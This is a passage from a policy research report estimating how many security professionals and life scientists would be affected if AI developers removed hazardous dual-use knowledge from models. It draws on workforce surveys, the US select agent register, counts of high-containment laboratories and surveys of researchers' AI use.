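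If ISC2 overestimates every country as much as it apparently overestimates Britain, the worldwide total falls from 8–10 million to 3–4 million. But Britain may not be typical, and the government's definition may be too narrow, so a plausible worldwide range is 3–10 million, with 5 million as a central figure. CyberSeek (2025), in its first worldwide estimate, put the total at 4.97 million, with a range of 4.4–5.5 million, including IT staff with significant security duties.

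### How many need to know attack techniques

Much security work does not require knowledge that an AI developer would want to remove from a model. For example, a compliance officer can check whether a bank's password policy meets a regulation without knowing how to write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. Penetration testers do need to know this, as do malware analysts, who take malicious programs apart to find out how they work, and vulnerability researchers, who look for unknown flaws. Incident responders need to recognise an intruder's techniques from the traces left behind.

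Three sources divide security work into roles. ISC2's 2024 study asked respondents worldwide about the focus of their job. ISC2's *2024 Cybersecurity Workforce Survey* (2024) reports which of 12 standard job profiles best fitted respondents in the European Union. The *Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September* (2026), by the recruitment company CyberSN, sorts 235,786 US job postings by the work employers described.

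| Role | ISC2, worldwide | ISC2, EU | CyberSN, US postings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security testing or other offensive work | 2% | 4% | 4.6% |
| Incident response | 3% | 5% | 3.6% |
| Threat intelligence | 3% | 5% | not separate |
| Vulnerability management or research | 3% | 4% | 2.3% |
| Digital forensics | 1% | 4% | not separate |
| Total | 12% | 22% | 10.5% |

In the worldwide survey, governance and risk management (16%) was a larger category than all the attack-related roles combined (12%), and management made up another 14%. The EU share of attack-related roles is higher partly because respondents chose from a different list of roles. In the worldwide survey, 26% answered that they were managers or generalists. Without them, the attack-related share rises to 16%. The European list has no entry for generalists, and its only general management role is chief information security officer.

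The rows do not match exactly. Vulnerability management is mostly tracking known flaws and making sure that someone installs the updates, which takes less knowledge of attacks than finding new flaws. CyberSN's offensive category includes engineers who test the security of their own company's applications, and its research category includes cryptography specialists. Its figures also measure hiring, so roles with high turnover appear larger than they are. The offensive share of postings was also 4.6% in the first nine months of 2023, which suggests that it is stable, although postings for penetration testers fell 27% between the second and third quarters of 2026.

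ISC2's samples probably contain too few people who do the technical work themselves. Just over half of the 2024 respondents were managers or executives, and only 3% were junior staff. Only 4% of EU respondents had no security certification, even though many people enter the field from ordinary IT jobs.

Certification totals do little to correct this. ISC2 has nearly 675,000 members, candidates and associates, but candidates are still working towards a certification, and some members no longer practise. Its best-known certificate, the CISSP, covers the whole field from risk management to software development, so holding it is weak evidence that someone works with attack techniques. A count of active holders of a penetration-testing certificate would be more useful, though many testers have none and others have several.

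Companies use bug-bounty platforms to pay outsiders who report flaws in their software. Some of these people are students or hobbyists whom no workforce survey counts. Registering is usually free, so the number of accounts includes people who never submit a report. The number of people who earned a reward in the past year would be closer to the number of active researchers. Some of those researchers are penetration testers doing extra work in the evenings, and adding them to a workforce estimate would count them twice.

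Staff outside the attack-related roles sometimes need the same knowledge. For example, someone monitoring a network who sees a strange login has to judge whether it fits a known method of attack. Including secure operations, network monitoring, secure software development and generalists raises the share in ISC2's worldwide survey from 12% to 39%. Similarly, 46% of the 514,359 US job postings in CyberSeek's data between May 2024 and April 2025 involved "protection and defense", a category that includes incident response and the analysis of threats and vulnerabilities. The average posting fell into about two and a half of CyberSeek's five categories, so many of these jobs combine defence with governance or system design.

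If 10% to 22% of the world's 5 million security workers do attack-related work, between 500,000 and 1.1 million people have jobs that centre on attack techniques or their traces. Uncertainty about the size of the workforce widens this range to roughly 300,000 to 2.2 million. Perhaps 100,000 to 200,000 of the people in the central estimate are penetration testers or similar specialists. Another million or more people probably need knowledge of attack techniques or their traces occasionally.

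Even the lowest of these figures for attack-related jobs is too high for a developer to vet each person. Vetting employers instead would require fewer decisions, but there are many small employers. Britain alone has 2,603 firms that sell security products or services, according to the UK government's *Cyber security sectoral analysis 2026* (2026), and the typical firm has only three or four people in security roles.

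## Licence registers and laboratory counts for the most hazardous work

Occupation codes and workforce surveys don't show how many people handle the most dangerous materials. Governments license some of this work, and the licence registers list each person or site, so their totals are much more reliable than estimates from a sample. These totals help to estimate t, the share of an occupation whose work touches hazardous topics. But a register leaves out everyone who needs to know about a dangerous pathogen but doesn't handle it.

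### The US register of people who handle dangerous pathogens

In the United States, an organisation must register with the government to possess, use or transfer "select agents and toxins". These are pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten human, animal or plant health, such as the organisms that cause anthrax, Ebola and foot-and-mouth disease, a bacterium that makes crops wilt, and the toxin ricin. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *2024 Annual Report*, 230 organisations were registered at the end of 2024, and 8,902 people had approval to work with the materials.

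Everyone who wants access must first pass a security risk assessment. The FBI searches electronic records for legal grounds to exclude the person, such as a serious criminal conviction, illegal drug use or unlawful presence in the country. Approval lasts three years. In 2024 the programme granted 4,210 new or renewed approvals and excluded 18 people. The assessment does not test scientific knowledge, and an approved person may work with the material every day or hardly ever. The officials responsible for an organisation's compliance need an assessment too, even if they do no experiments.

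| Type of organisation | Share of organisations | Approvals | Approvals per organisation (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 36% | 3,517 | 42 |
| Federal government | 13% | 2,763 | 92 |
| Commercial | 17% | 1,221 | 31 |
| State and local government | 29% | 972 | 15 |
| Private non-profit | 5% | 752 | 65 |
| Total | 100% | 9,225 | 40 |

The approvals add up to more than 8,902 because some people have access at several organisations. The academic figure is about 2.5 times the number of microbiologists that the occupation statistics count at state universities and colleges, which is further evidence that those statistics leave out many academics who work with pathogens.

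The group had 10,639 members in 2010, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (Merler and colleagues, 2013), and shrank by 16% over the next 14 years. Between 2015 and 2024, 105 organisations gave up their registrations.

The latest headcount appears to be the 2024 one, which the Federal Select Agent Program published in September 2025. For 2025, the program has published a summary of how quickly it sends out inspection reports (Federal Select Agent Program, 2026), but apparently no annual report yet. The government changed the list of agents in January 2025, so the next headcount may not be fully comparable.

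### Who falls outside the register

Staff in diagnostic laboratories can handle select agents without approval. A hospital technician may work on a patient's sample at an open bench and learn only later that it contains the bacterium that causes tularaemia. An unregistered laboratory that identifies a select agent must report it, then either register, or send the sample to a registered organisation, or destroy the sample. The Federal Select Agent Program received 1,484 reports of identified select agents in 2024, about 360 of them from unregistered laboratories.

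Its figures for 2024 show that unregistered organisations provided medical checks or treatment to 876 people after accidental releases, and registered ones to 69. Nobody fell ill. The 876 includes only people involved in accidents reported in one year, so the number of diagnostic staff who could encounter a select agent must be far larger. These staff need to know how to recognise the organisms, how infection spreads in a laboratory and which drugs work against it.

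Many researchers work with dangerous pathogens that are not on the select agent list. The list omits the bacterium that causes tuberculosis and the virus that causes COVID-19, although laboratories often take strict precautions when they grow them. *Mapping Biosafety Level 3 Laboratories by Publications*, a report from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, notes that a second set of US rules covers federally funded institutions that work with recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different sources). Many experiments fall outside both sets of rules, so some US laboratories that study such pathogens are not registered with the government. The microbiologist who develops gene therapies probably needs no approval either, because the usual viral vectors are not select agents.

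The programme can also exempt a weakened strain or a less potent form of a toxin. It publishes these exemptions so that others can use the same material without registering. Researchers who work only with killed samples generally need no approval. An epidemiologist who models how anthrax would spread through a city doesn't need approval either, because she works with published data rather than the bacterium.

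### Counts of high-containment laboratories

No international register lists the people who work with dangerous pathogens, but several groups have counted the laboratories. There are four biosafety levels. Level 4, or maximum containment, is for lethal, contagious pathogens with few or no effective treatments, such as the Ebola virus. Level 3 is for pathogens that cause serious disease that may be preventable or treatable.

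King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023* lists 69 level-4 laboratories in 27 countries, of which 51 were operating, three were under construction and 15 were planned. The researchers started from earlier lists, searched websites and scientific literature, contacted the laboratories and asked outside experts to review the result. Governments run most of these laboratories for public health. Ten of the 66 with a known owner belong to universities, and 13 are mainly for defence.

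Other counts differ widely. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues, 2026) cites a World Health Organization figure of 43 and a count of 110 by Muluneh and colleagues. The counts differ partly because some include laboratories that are not operating yet. The King's College total includes 51 operating laboratories, which is fairly close to the WHO figure. Similarly, the Federation of American Scientists counted 12 level-4 laboratories in the United States in 2008, while the government's audit office counted five. But the 12 included three under construction and two of unconfirmed status, which leaves seven. The count of 110 is harder to reconcile with the others.

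None of these sources gives the number of staff. *Framework for Leadership and Training of Biosafety Level 4 Laboratory Workers* (2008) describes the people who had made careers in this environment as a small, close-knit group. The average organisation on the US register has about 40 users, and the average federal one has about 90. If level-4 laboratories have similar numbers, the 51 in operation have roughly 2,000 to 4,600 users in total. With 110 laboratories, the upper figure would be about 10,000. The lower figures are more plausible because about half of the laboratories whose size is known have less floor space than a singles tennis court.

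Level-3 laboratories are far more numerous. Muluneh and colleagues found 3,515 in 149 countries, with 47.1%, or about 1,660, in the United States. Only 181 organisations on the select-agent register have approval to work in a level-3 laboratory. One organisation can run several, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many of the US laboratories do no registered work. If each of the 3,515 laboratories has 10 to 40 users, which is a guess, 35,000 to 140,000 people use them worldwide.

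King's College London also found 57 laboratories that call themselves "BSL3+", meaning level 3 with extra precautions for riskier work, such as research on highly pathogenic bird flu. These laboratories would help indicate who works on the topics that developers most want to remove, but no international guidance defines the term, and governments don't have to declare these laboratories under the Biological Weapons Convention, as they do level-4 laboratories.

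### Chemical sites and emergency responders

Chemistry has no comparable register of people. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, governments declare industrial sites that make or use certain chemicals above set amounts. They have declared several thousand sites worldwide, but most produce ordinary organic chemicals in bulk and handle no warfare agents. The declarations do not include the number of chemists at each site who work with toxic substances, and governments need not declare laboratories that make very small amounts of the most restricted chemicals for research or medicine.

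Hazardous-materials responders are emergency workers who deal with chemical spills and leaks. In the United States, employers certify that their responders have the required training, so no single national register covers them. Training ranges from recognising a spill and calling for help to entering the area and stopping the leak. Only the more advanced responders are likely to need detailed knowledge of toxic chemicals. The value of t for chemical safety therefore remains a guess.

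### An estimate based on skill

A different approach is to estimate how many people have a dangerous skill, whether or not they hold a licence. Kevin Esvelt, in *Pandemic virus prediction and the proliferation of accessible weapons of mass destruction*, his 2021 testimony to a committee of the US Congress, estimated how many people with doctorates could assemble most known viruses. Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, began with the more than two million people who had received a doctorate in the life sciences or bioengineering over the previous 30 years, according to OECD records. He assumed that one in twenty had relevant basic training and that one in twenty of those was practised enough:

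2,000,000 × 1/20 × 1/20 = 5,000.

The starting figure of two million is plausible. Esvelt notes that 25 people a day receive such a doctorate in the United States, which would be about 270,000 over 30 years at a constant rate. That is 14% of the two million, close to the country's 15% share of the world's research and development staff.

The two fractions have much weaker support. Esvelt presents them as deliberately low assumptions and cites no data for either. The table shows the result when each is half or double his value.

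| Share with basic training | 1 in 40 practised enough | 1 in 20 | 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 40 | 1,250 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| 1 in 20 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |

The highest result is 16 times the lowest. Esvelt adds that a similar number of technicians and students may have the skill, which would double every figure in the table.

In a later interview with the magazine Asterisk, *How to Prevent the Next Pandemic*, Esvelt estimated that 30,000 or more people could assemble an influenza virus, but he did not explain how he got that number. The earlier formula would give 30,000 if both fractions were about one in eight, or about one in eleven if technicians and students double the total. The later estimate also covers only influenza, whereas the earlier one covers most known viruses.

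Esvelt estimated how many people could do harm. His intermediate step is more useful than his final result for estimating how many people removal would affect. One in twenty of two million is 100,000 people with basic training, or 50,000 to 200,000 if the fraction is half or double his value. People with some training who are still learning a method probably have more questions about it than the few who have mastered it.

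### Handling an agent and asking about it

The 8,902 approved people equal nearly half the number of microbiologists in the United States (18,940), but only 2.5% of the broad count of life scientists and technicians (362,670). If the United States does the same share of this work as it has of level-3 laboratories (47.1%), the equivalent group worldwide is about 19,000 people. Scaling by research staff, as for the occupation counts, gives 59,000 to 89,000. The estimate of 19,000 may be closer, because the United States does an unusually large amount of this research. But its laboratories may be easier to find than those elsewhere, which would make 19,000 too low.

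| Group | Worldwide estimate |
|---|---|
| Users of level-4 laboratories | 2,000–10,000 |
| People with the skill in Esvelt's 2021 estimate | 1,250–20,000, excluding technicians and students |
| People who handle agents on the US list | 19,000–89,000 |
| Users of level-3 laboratories | 35,000–140,000 |
| People who work mainly on microbes | 230,000–350,000 |
| Life scientists and technicians | About 3.6 million |

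These groups overlap, so the rows cannot be added. The rows suggest that t for life scientists and technicians is between about 0.5%, counting only people who handle listed agents, and 10%, counting everyone who works mainly on microbes.

The lower end is a poor estimate of how many people need to ask about hazardous topics, because the law restricts possessing a pathogen but not reading about it. For example, scientists need special permission for a few kinds of "restricted experiment", such as making a select agent resistant to a drug where this could make the disease harder to control. The Federal Select Agent Program received only two requests for such experiments in 2024, both involving botulinum toxin, and approved them. But many more people need to understand drug resistance, including doctors who treat resistant infections, chemists who develop new antibiotics and officials who plan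 stockpiles of medicine.

Some approved people may never ask an AI assistant about the knowledge its developer removes. A plant pathologist who studies bacterial wilt needs a security risk assessment, but removing only knowledge of human pathogens would not affect her subject.

The register would still be convenient for an AI company that wanted to give some users a model with the hazardous knowledge intact, since the FBI has already checked everyone on it. But a company that relied on it alone would turn away diagnostic staff who treated an unidentified sample as harmless and may now have an urgent question about it.

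## Surveys of AI use among researchers

Registers and workforce statistics help count the people who may need dual-use knowledge. The next factor in the formula, u, is the share of these people who use AI assistants. The main evidence for it comes from surveys. Since 2023, publishers, journals, learned societies and AI companies have surveyed tens of thousands of scientists. Use has clearly grown, but estimates for 2025 alone range from 58% to 87%.

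In 2023 the journal *Nature* found that 31% of postdoctoral researchers used chatbots. Ithaka S+R, a non-profit that studies higher education, surveyed US biomedical researchers in early 2024 and found that 63% had tried generative AI (models that produce text, images or code) in their research.

The publishers Elsevier and Wiley have each repeated a survey of researchers' AI use. Elsevier's press release on its *Researcher of the Future* survey (2025) reports that the share of researchers who use AI tools for work rose from 37% in 2024 to 58% in 2025. The 37% presumably covers researchers alone, because the earlier survey also included clinicians and The Decoder's *Generative AI is already firmly anchored in science, according to survey* gives 31% for both groups together. Wiley's *AI Adoption Jumps to 84% Among Researchers* (2025) reports that use for research and publication tasks rose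 from 45% to 62% over the same period. The 45% comes from the first 1,043 of nearly 5,000 respondents, according to The Decoder's *Scientists see potential in AI, but hesitate to embrace it, survey finds*.

The highest figures come from BioInformatics, a market-research company that surveys life scientists. In April 2025, 87% of its respondents used AI in their work, up from 75% in 2023, according to Brown's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) is Everywhere in Life Science Labs in 2026*. The company surveyed another 443 researchers for its *2026 Perceptions of AI Survey Insights Beyond the Bench* (2026), but the public summary gives no newer adoption rate.

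Two surveys from 2026 measured how often scientists use AI. *Nature* polled 1,907 scientists for an article in June and found that 25% used AI daily, 26% weekly, 15% monthly and 34% never, according to the news site BizPac Review (2026). In September, *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, reported that nearly half of the scientists surveyed used some form of AI every day.

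Other surveys cover particular groups or ask narrower questions. *LLMs as Research Tools* (2024) reports a survey of 816 verified research article authors. For *How Are Academic Scientists Using AI in Teaching and Research?*, CSTEPS, a policy research centre at Arizona State University, surveyed a nationally representative sample of US science and engineering faculty. Springer Nature, a third publisher, ran a survey in 2025 that Trivedi, Matricardi and Kaindl (2026) describe in *Researchers embrace AI. The disclosure gap is the challenge*. It ran a much larger one for *Early-career researchers lead shift towards AI-first discovery in research workflows* (2026). PolicyViz's *Many Researchers Use AI. Most Want Their Professional Associations to Help* (2026) reports that Anthropic surveyed social scientists. The Microbiology Society's *What do microbiologists think about artificial intelligence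 (AI)?* (2026) covers microbiologists, who are the closest of these groups to dangerous pathogens.

| Date | Survey | Who answered | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | *Nature*, cited by Ithaka S+R | Postdoctoral researchers | Use of chatbots | 31% |
| 2023 | BioInformatics, cited by Brown | Life scientists | Current use of AI at work | 75% |
| Dec 2023–Feb 2024 | Elsevier, cited by The Decoder | 2,999 researchers and clinicians, online | Use of AI for work | 31% (researchers alone: 37%) |
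| Feb–Mar 2024 | Ithaka S+R | 770 US biomedical researchers, emailed from a national faculty list | Generative AI in research | 63% ever, 40% currently, 7% regularly |
| 2024 | *LLMs as Research Tools* | 816 verified authors of articles | Language models in any part of research | 81% |
| 2024 | Wiley | First 1,043 of nearly 5,000 researchers | Research and publication tasks | 45% |
| Apr 2025 | BioInformatics, cited by Brown | 408 life scientists | Current use of AI at work | 87% |
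| Aug–Sep 2025 | Elsevier | 3,234 researchers in 113 countries | Use of AI tools for work | 58% |
| 2025 | Wiley | 2,430 researchers | Any aspect of work; research and publication tasks | 84%; 62% |
| 2025 | Trivedi and colleagues | 1,017 researchers | Frequent or occasional use in research or publishing | 69% |
| Published 2025 | CSTEPS | 232 US science and engineering faculty, nationally representative | Generative AI in teaching or research | 65% |
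| Feb–Mar 2026 | Anthropic, cited by PolicyViz | 1,260 social scientists | Ever tried chatbots in research | Over 80% |
| Mar 2026 | Microbiology Society | 63 people in microbiology | Current use of AI in research | 79% |
| Mar 2026 | Springer Nature | 10,480 researchers in 117 countries | Frequent use for gathering information and editing | Nearly 50% |
| June 2026 | *Nature*, cited by BizPac Review | 1,907 scientists | Frequency of use | 25% daily, 51% at least weekly |
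| Published Sep 2026 | Codreanu and colleagues | 637 US and UK scientists from online panels | Daily use of any form of AI | 47% |

### Why surveys from the same year disagree

Adoption rates can differ ninefold depending on how a survey defines use. Among Ithaka S+R's biomedical respondents, 63% had used generative AI in their research at some point, 40% were still using it and 7% used it regularly. About 15% said they regularly used generative AI to check grammar, twice as many as said they regularly used it for research, so some respondents evidently did not think of editing as research.

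The purpose a survey asks about matters nearly as much. In Wiley's 2025 survey, 84% of respondents used AI for "any aspect of their work" (NordMedia Network, *Wiley Releases Comprehensive AI Guidelines after Global Survey Findings*), but only 62% used it for research or publication tasks. Elsevier found a similar gap that year. According to a digest of its full report, *Researcher of the Future* (2025), 84% had used AI tools at some point and 58% had used them for work.

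CSTEPS's figure of 65% covers faculty who used generative AI in teaching or research, including those who only used it for tasks like writing exam questions. Since 20% used it in both, the share who used it in research could be anywhere between 20% and 65%. Gabrielle O'Brien, Parker and colleagues (2025), in *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists who program*, cite the whole 65% as use in research.

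Surveys also define AI differently. Codreanu and colleagues included specialised models, such as those that predict protein structure, and their respondents used these about as much as coding assistants. A structural biologist who runs such a model every day but never uses a chatbot could count as a daily user. This may partly explain why 47% of their respondents used AI daily, compared with 25% in *Nature*'s poll three months earlier.

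Recruitment probably explains another part. Codreanu and colleagues recruited respondents through online panels, and Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, notes that frequent AI users may be over-represented. People who join these panels may well be more willing than their colleagues to try new software. *Nature*'s sample could be biased the opposite way. Almost 48% of its respondents felt negative about AI and 30% positive, and people with strong objections may be especially keen to answer a poll about it.

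A random sample solves this problem only if most of the people in it respond. Ithaka S+R emailed 90,091 faculty members, of whom about 24,000 worked in biomedical fields, and received 2,459 complete answers, a response rate of 2.7%. It gives a margin of error of 3 percentage points for the biomedical results, but that covers only chance variation. If AI users were twice as likely to reply as non-users, the true share of current users would be 25% rather than the reported 40%, and if non-users were twice as likely to reply, it would be 57%.

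In June 2024 the Max Planck and Fraunhofer societies, two large German research organisations, invited all their employees to take part in a survey (Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, 2025). The 6,215 researchers who completed it were broadly representative of the two organisations (190researchblog, *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence in Research*). The survey covered AI tools in general.

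O'Brien, Parker and colleagues could not calculate a response rate because they advertised through mailing lists and online communities, and anyone who received the link could pass it on. Their 868 responses are useful for comparing groups of scientists who program, but a simple percentage from this sample would be weak evidence about scientists as a whole.

Reported AI use varies substantially by country and career stage, though less than it does with the wording of the question. In Elsevier's 2025 survey, China had the highest rate of use for work, at 69%. In the same survey, 79% of Chinese researchers thought that AI would save them research time, compared with 54% in the United States. Eastern and South-Eastern Asia has about 41% of the world's researchers, so a survey of American faculty probably understates use worldwide.

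Springer Nature found that 48% of researchers with less than three years' experience used AI frequently, compared with 34% of those with 20 years or more. Its overall figure, nearly 50%, is at least as high as both, so either mid-career researchers use AI most or the company calculated the figures differently. O'Brien, Parker and colleagues found the highest adoption among students and inexperienced programmers. Ithaka S+R surveyed faculty with a median of 20 years' experience, so its results omit most doctoral students and postdocs.

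### Accounting for 58% and 87%

Among the 2025 surveys, Elsevier's 58% and BioInformatics' 87% are the furthest apart. Growth in use cannot explain the gap, because BioInformatics ran its survey about four months before Elsevier. Chance cannot explain it either, because a random sample of 408 people would have a margin of error of only about 3 points.

The 87% in BioInformatics' *Artificial Intelligence (A.I.) in Life Science* (2025) refers to people who use AI for "work-related research tasks". It is therefore best compared with the 58% of Elsevier's respondents who had used AI for work, rather than the 84% who had ever used it for any purpose. That leaves a gap of 29 points. Elsevier's wording should have raised its figure, since the 58% includes everyone who has "already used AI tools for work" (Evans, *How AI is transforming researchers' daily work*, 2026), whereas BioInformatics reports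 current use.

The two groups of respondents differ, but probably not enough to account for the gap. BioInformatics surveyed people in universities, government and industry. In Elsevier's survey, about two-thirds of corporate researchers had used AI for work, according to IT Brief UK's *One in three corporate researchers have yet to use AI tools* (2025). Even if all of BioInformatics' respondents had worked for companies, that would explain only about 9 of the 29 points. If they had all instead been researchers in China, that would explain 11.

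Life scientists may also use AI more than researchers in other fields, but the evidence is weak. Ithaka S+R found that biomedical researchers were clearly more interested in using generative AI than people in the humanities and arts, but only about as interested as social and physical scientists.

The most likely explanation is that BioInformatics counts more kinds of software as AI. Brown says life scientists encounter AI in image-recognition programs, data-analysis platforms and automation built into existing laboratory systems, among other places. A technician whose microscope software counts cells automatically could truthfully say that they use AI. The company's earlier result of 75% use in 2023 supports this explanation, because *Nature* found that year that 31% of postdocs used chatbots. Postdocs are relatively young, so there is little reason to think that other life scientists were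 more than twice as likely to use chatbots.

Part of the gap may come from who chose to answer a market-research questionnaire about AI, but nobody can say how much without the company's recruitment records. Elsevier's 58% and Wiley's 62% are better starting points than 87% for estimating the use of AI assistants in 2025.

### Use in biology, biomedicine and chemistry

The Microbiology Society's survey is the most relevant to dangerous pathogens, but it is too small to be very informative. Of the 63 people who responded in March 2026, 79% used AI in their research. Even if they were a random sample of microbiologists, the true rate could be anywhere from about 69% to 89%, and members interested in AI were probably more likely to respond. Still, the result gives no sign that microbiologists avoid AI. The question covered AI in general, so the result does not show how many microbiologists use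 AI assistants.

Ithaka S+R's survey of biomedical researchers is larger and more detailed, but it dates from early 2024. It counted specialised biomedical models as generative AI. This inflated the results only slightly, because nearly eight in ten of those who had used generative AI had used general-purpose products, and 14% had used tools designed for biomedicine.

There does not appear to be a comparable survey specifically of chemists. Most of the surveys recruit people who publish. Nearly all of Wiley's respondents in 2024, for example, had submitted an article or planned to, according to Chemistry World. Process-safety engineers are therefore even less likely than chemists to appear in the results. Hospital microbiologists and laboratory technicians, who make up a large part of the workforce counts, are also likely to be missed.

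A weekly rate is the most useful for the formula, because the next factor, q, is the number of questions per user per week. The rate in *Nature*'s poll was 51% in June 2026. If users were twice as likely as non-users to answer that poll, the true rate would be about 34%. In Codreanu and colleagues' survey, according to Hall, 77% used AI intensively or frequently, including specialised models. A reasonable value of u for researchers in 2026 is therefore 50%, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%, which is much narrower than the ranges for most of the other factors. A value of 50% represents rapid growth since 2023, when about 19% of all postdocs used chatbots at least weekly (60% of those who used them at all).

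The rate could be lower among people who handle dangerous pathogens, because many of them work for governments, which may restrict outside services, and their data can be sensitive. At the Max Planck and Fraunhofer societies, legal uncertainty, lack of knowledge and data protection were among the most common reasons for limited use of AI. But the questions in a removal category often come from people who never handle the agent, and nothing suggests that these people use AI assistants less than other scientists do.

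One company's choice of which categories of knowledge to remove from its models could affect most of these users. ChatGPT was the main tool of 71% of the AI users in Elsevier's 2025 survey. Springer Nature found that general-purpose models made up 75.9% of all the tools its respondents mentioned in 2026, and that only 11% had institutional funding for their main tool. Most of the others used free versions or paid out of their own pockets. An AI company that used universities and employers to offer a model with the hazardous knowledge intact would therefore have to persuade many scientists to switch accounts.

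### What researchers use AI for

Researchers use AI mostly for reading and writing. The most common uses among Ithaka S+R's biomedical respondents were checking grammar, extracting information from papers, and administrative tasks such as email. Far fewer had used generative AI for experiments.

| Task | Share of US biomedical researchers who had used generative AI for it, early 2024 |
|---|---|
| Checking and improving grammar | 31% |
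| Extracting knowledge from the literature | 25% |
| Administrative tasks | 22% |
| Finding articles and other resources | 16% |
| Drafting grant proposals | 10% |
| Generating hypotheses | 7% |
| Designing experiments | 6% |
| Testing hypotheses | 4% |

Later surveys show a similar pattern at higher levels of use. In Elsevier's 2025 survey, 61% used AI to find and summarise research, 51% for literature reviews and 38% to analyse data. More than half said they would not use it to design experiments. The microbiologists surveyed in 2026 also mentioned data analysis, coding and developing ideas. In publishing, 51% of them used AI to find or understand papers and 49% for authors' tasks such as language editing, but only 10% used it to review papers and 5% for work as journal editors. OpenAI's usage data are consistent with these surveys, with reading and writing accounting for over half of the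 average scientist's scientific messages (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026, *Science at the Frontier*).

This pattern probably limits the number of affected questions. When a virologist asks an assistant to correct the English in her manuscript or summarize a paper she has uploaded, the text she supplies contains most of what the model needs, and the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could still use text in the prompt. Removal would matter more if she asked why her virus cultures kept dying, because the model would have to rely on its training or on what it could find on the web.

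However, the surveys can't supply the factor h, because they sort use by kind of task and not by subject. The task alone doesn't determine whether a question falls in a removal category. A literature search on how bird flu adapts to mammals may touch a topic that a developer has removed, while designing an experiment on soil bacteria may have nothing to do with hazardous knowledge.

None of these surveys appears to measure how often scientists ask an assistant about pathogens or toxic agents, or how often it refuses to answer. Researchers reported more general obstacles. In Wiley's 2024 survey, for example, 54% named ethical concerns, 51% inaccurate results and 47% data protection. In Ithaka S+R's survey, 74% of researchers considered inaccuracy a moderate or large barrier.

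A question about refusals would help to measure how much blocking hinders scientists, but it would probably miss most of the harm from removal, because a scientist who notices a worse answer is likely to describe the assistant as inaccurate. To detect removal, a survey would have to ask which subjects got poor answers, and researchers would then have to compare those subjects with what the developer had removed.

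### Why publications show so much less use

Studies that count AI use in published papers give a far lower figure than surveys of scientists. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimated that 1.5% of scientific publications in 2024 used or customised a foundation model, up from 0.06% in 2016. Foundation models are large pretrained models that people can adapt to many tasks, and they include models for images, speech and proteins as well as AI assistants.

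Trišović and colleagues began with 1,629 such models and found 522,248 papers that cited at least one of them. They then used a language model to classify the sentences around each citation. They counted a paper as adopting a model if it used the model unchanged or customised it, for example by training it further on the researchers' own data, but not if it only mentioned the model as background. Counting all the citing papers would have overestimated adoption by 160% over the previous five years.

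Language models accounted for about 29% of adoption in 2024, or roughly 0.4% of publications. Vision models, which analyse images, accounted for nearly half. In biology and chemistry, models built for biology were the most common. In surveys from the same year, 45% of researchers reported using AI for research and publication tasks (Wiley), and 81% reported using it in some part of their research (*LLMs as Research Tools*). Both figures are more than a hundred times the share of papers that used a language model.

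Most of this difference comes from what authors are expected to report. A paper has to describe everything another scientist would need to interpret and repeat the work. A model that classified the study's images belongs in the methods section, but an assistant that improved the grammar or found some of the references usually does not. Editing and finding references are the most common uses of AI assistants, so a scientist can use one every day without any of her papers counting as adoption. Trišović and colleagues make the same point, saying that surveys do not show how central the models were to the work.

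Some authors also don't report AI use that they arguably should. In a 2025 *Nature* poll of 5,000 researchers, relatively few said they had used AI to prepare manuscripts, and those who had often did not disclose it, according to Library Learning Space (2025). Other researchers avoid relying on disclosure by looking for traces of AI in the writing itself. Andrew Gray estimated that as many as 1% of the articles published in 2023 showed signs of generative AI, according to Ithaka S+R. This is far below the survey figures, but light editing leaves few traces.

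The method also misses papers that mention ChatGPT without citing a publication about it, and papers that cite a model once as background and later use it without citing it again. The data cover mainly English-language publications, and Trišović and colleagues could read the full text only of open-access papers, although they weighted the results to compensate. Delay also lowers the figure, because a paper that appeared in 2024 often describes work from a year or more earlier. Scientists in every field tended to use models that were at least three years old when they published.

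The publication study is therefore weak evidence of how many scientists ask AI assistants questions. It is better evidence on the use of specialised models. Over three years, the use of unmodified foundation models grew by an average of 162% a year in chemistry and 107% a year in biology, the two sciences most relevant to removing hazardous text from an assistant's training data. Such removal would not change the specialised models, so a biologist who relies on one to predict a protein's structure could still do so as well as before.

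## Surveys of AI use among security and chemical-safety staff

The central estimates are about five million security workers and three million life scientists, so the rate of AI adoption among security workers strongly influences the total number of affected questions. Membership organisations and training companies survey security workers about AI every year. Most of these surveys record what an employer's security team has installed, which can differ widely from what each member does. None of them covers chemical-safety staff.

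### Teams that have integrated AI tools

The most widely quoted figures come from two surveys by ISC2, which sells certifications and training to security professionals. In May 2025, ISC2 (2025) posted a questionnaire on its members' dashboard for ten days, and 436 people with security responsibilities completed it. Of these, 30% said their teams had integrated AI security tools, 42% said their teams were testing or evaluating them, and 10% said their teams had no clear plans to adopt them. In July and August, ISC2 put a similar question to 16,029 people in its main annual study. In that study, 28% had integrated the tools, 19% were testing them and 22% were at an early stage of evaluation. The two results agree to within the smaller survey's sampling error of about 4 points.

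Neither figure measures the share of security professionals who put questions to an AI assistant, although ISC2 announced the first as the share "already using AI tools". ISC2's definition of AI security tools covers generative AI, security products with AI built in, and agents that act automatically. An analyst whose company runs antivirus software that uses AI to isolate infected laptops could therefore count towards the 28% without ever having opened an assistant. A penetration tester who consults ChatGPT every day would not count if his employer had installed no AI security tools. The question is also ambiguous for the 31% of respondents in the main study who were consultants or worked on clients' networks, because "their" team could be their own or the client's.

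The breakdown by employer suggests that the answers partly reflect how organisations buy software. In ISC2's May survey, the rate was 37% in organisations with more than 10,000 employees and 20% in those with fewer than 100. It was 38% in industrial companies, 21% in financial services and 16% in the public sector. The survey had 436 respondents, so some of these groups must have been small. A bank that is slow to approve new products may still employ many analysts who already use an assistant on their own.

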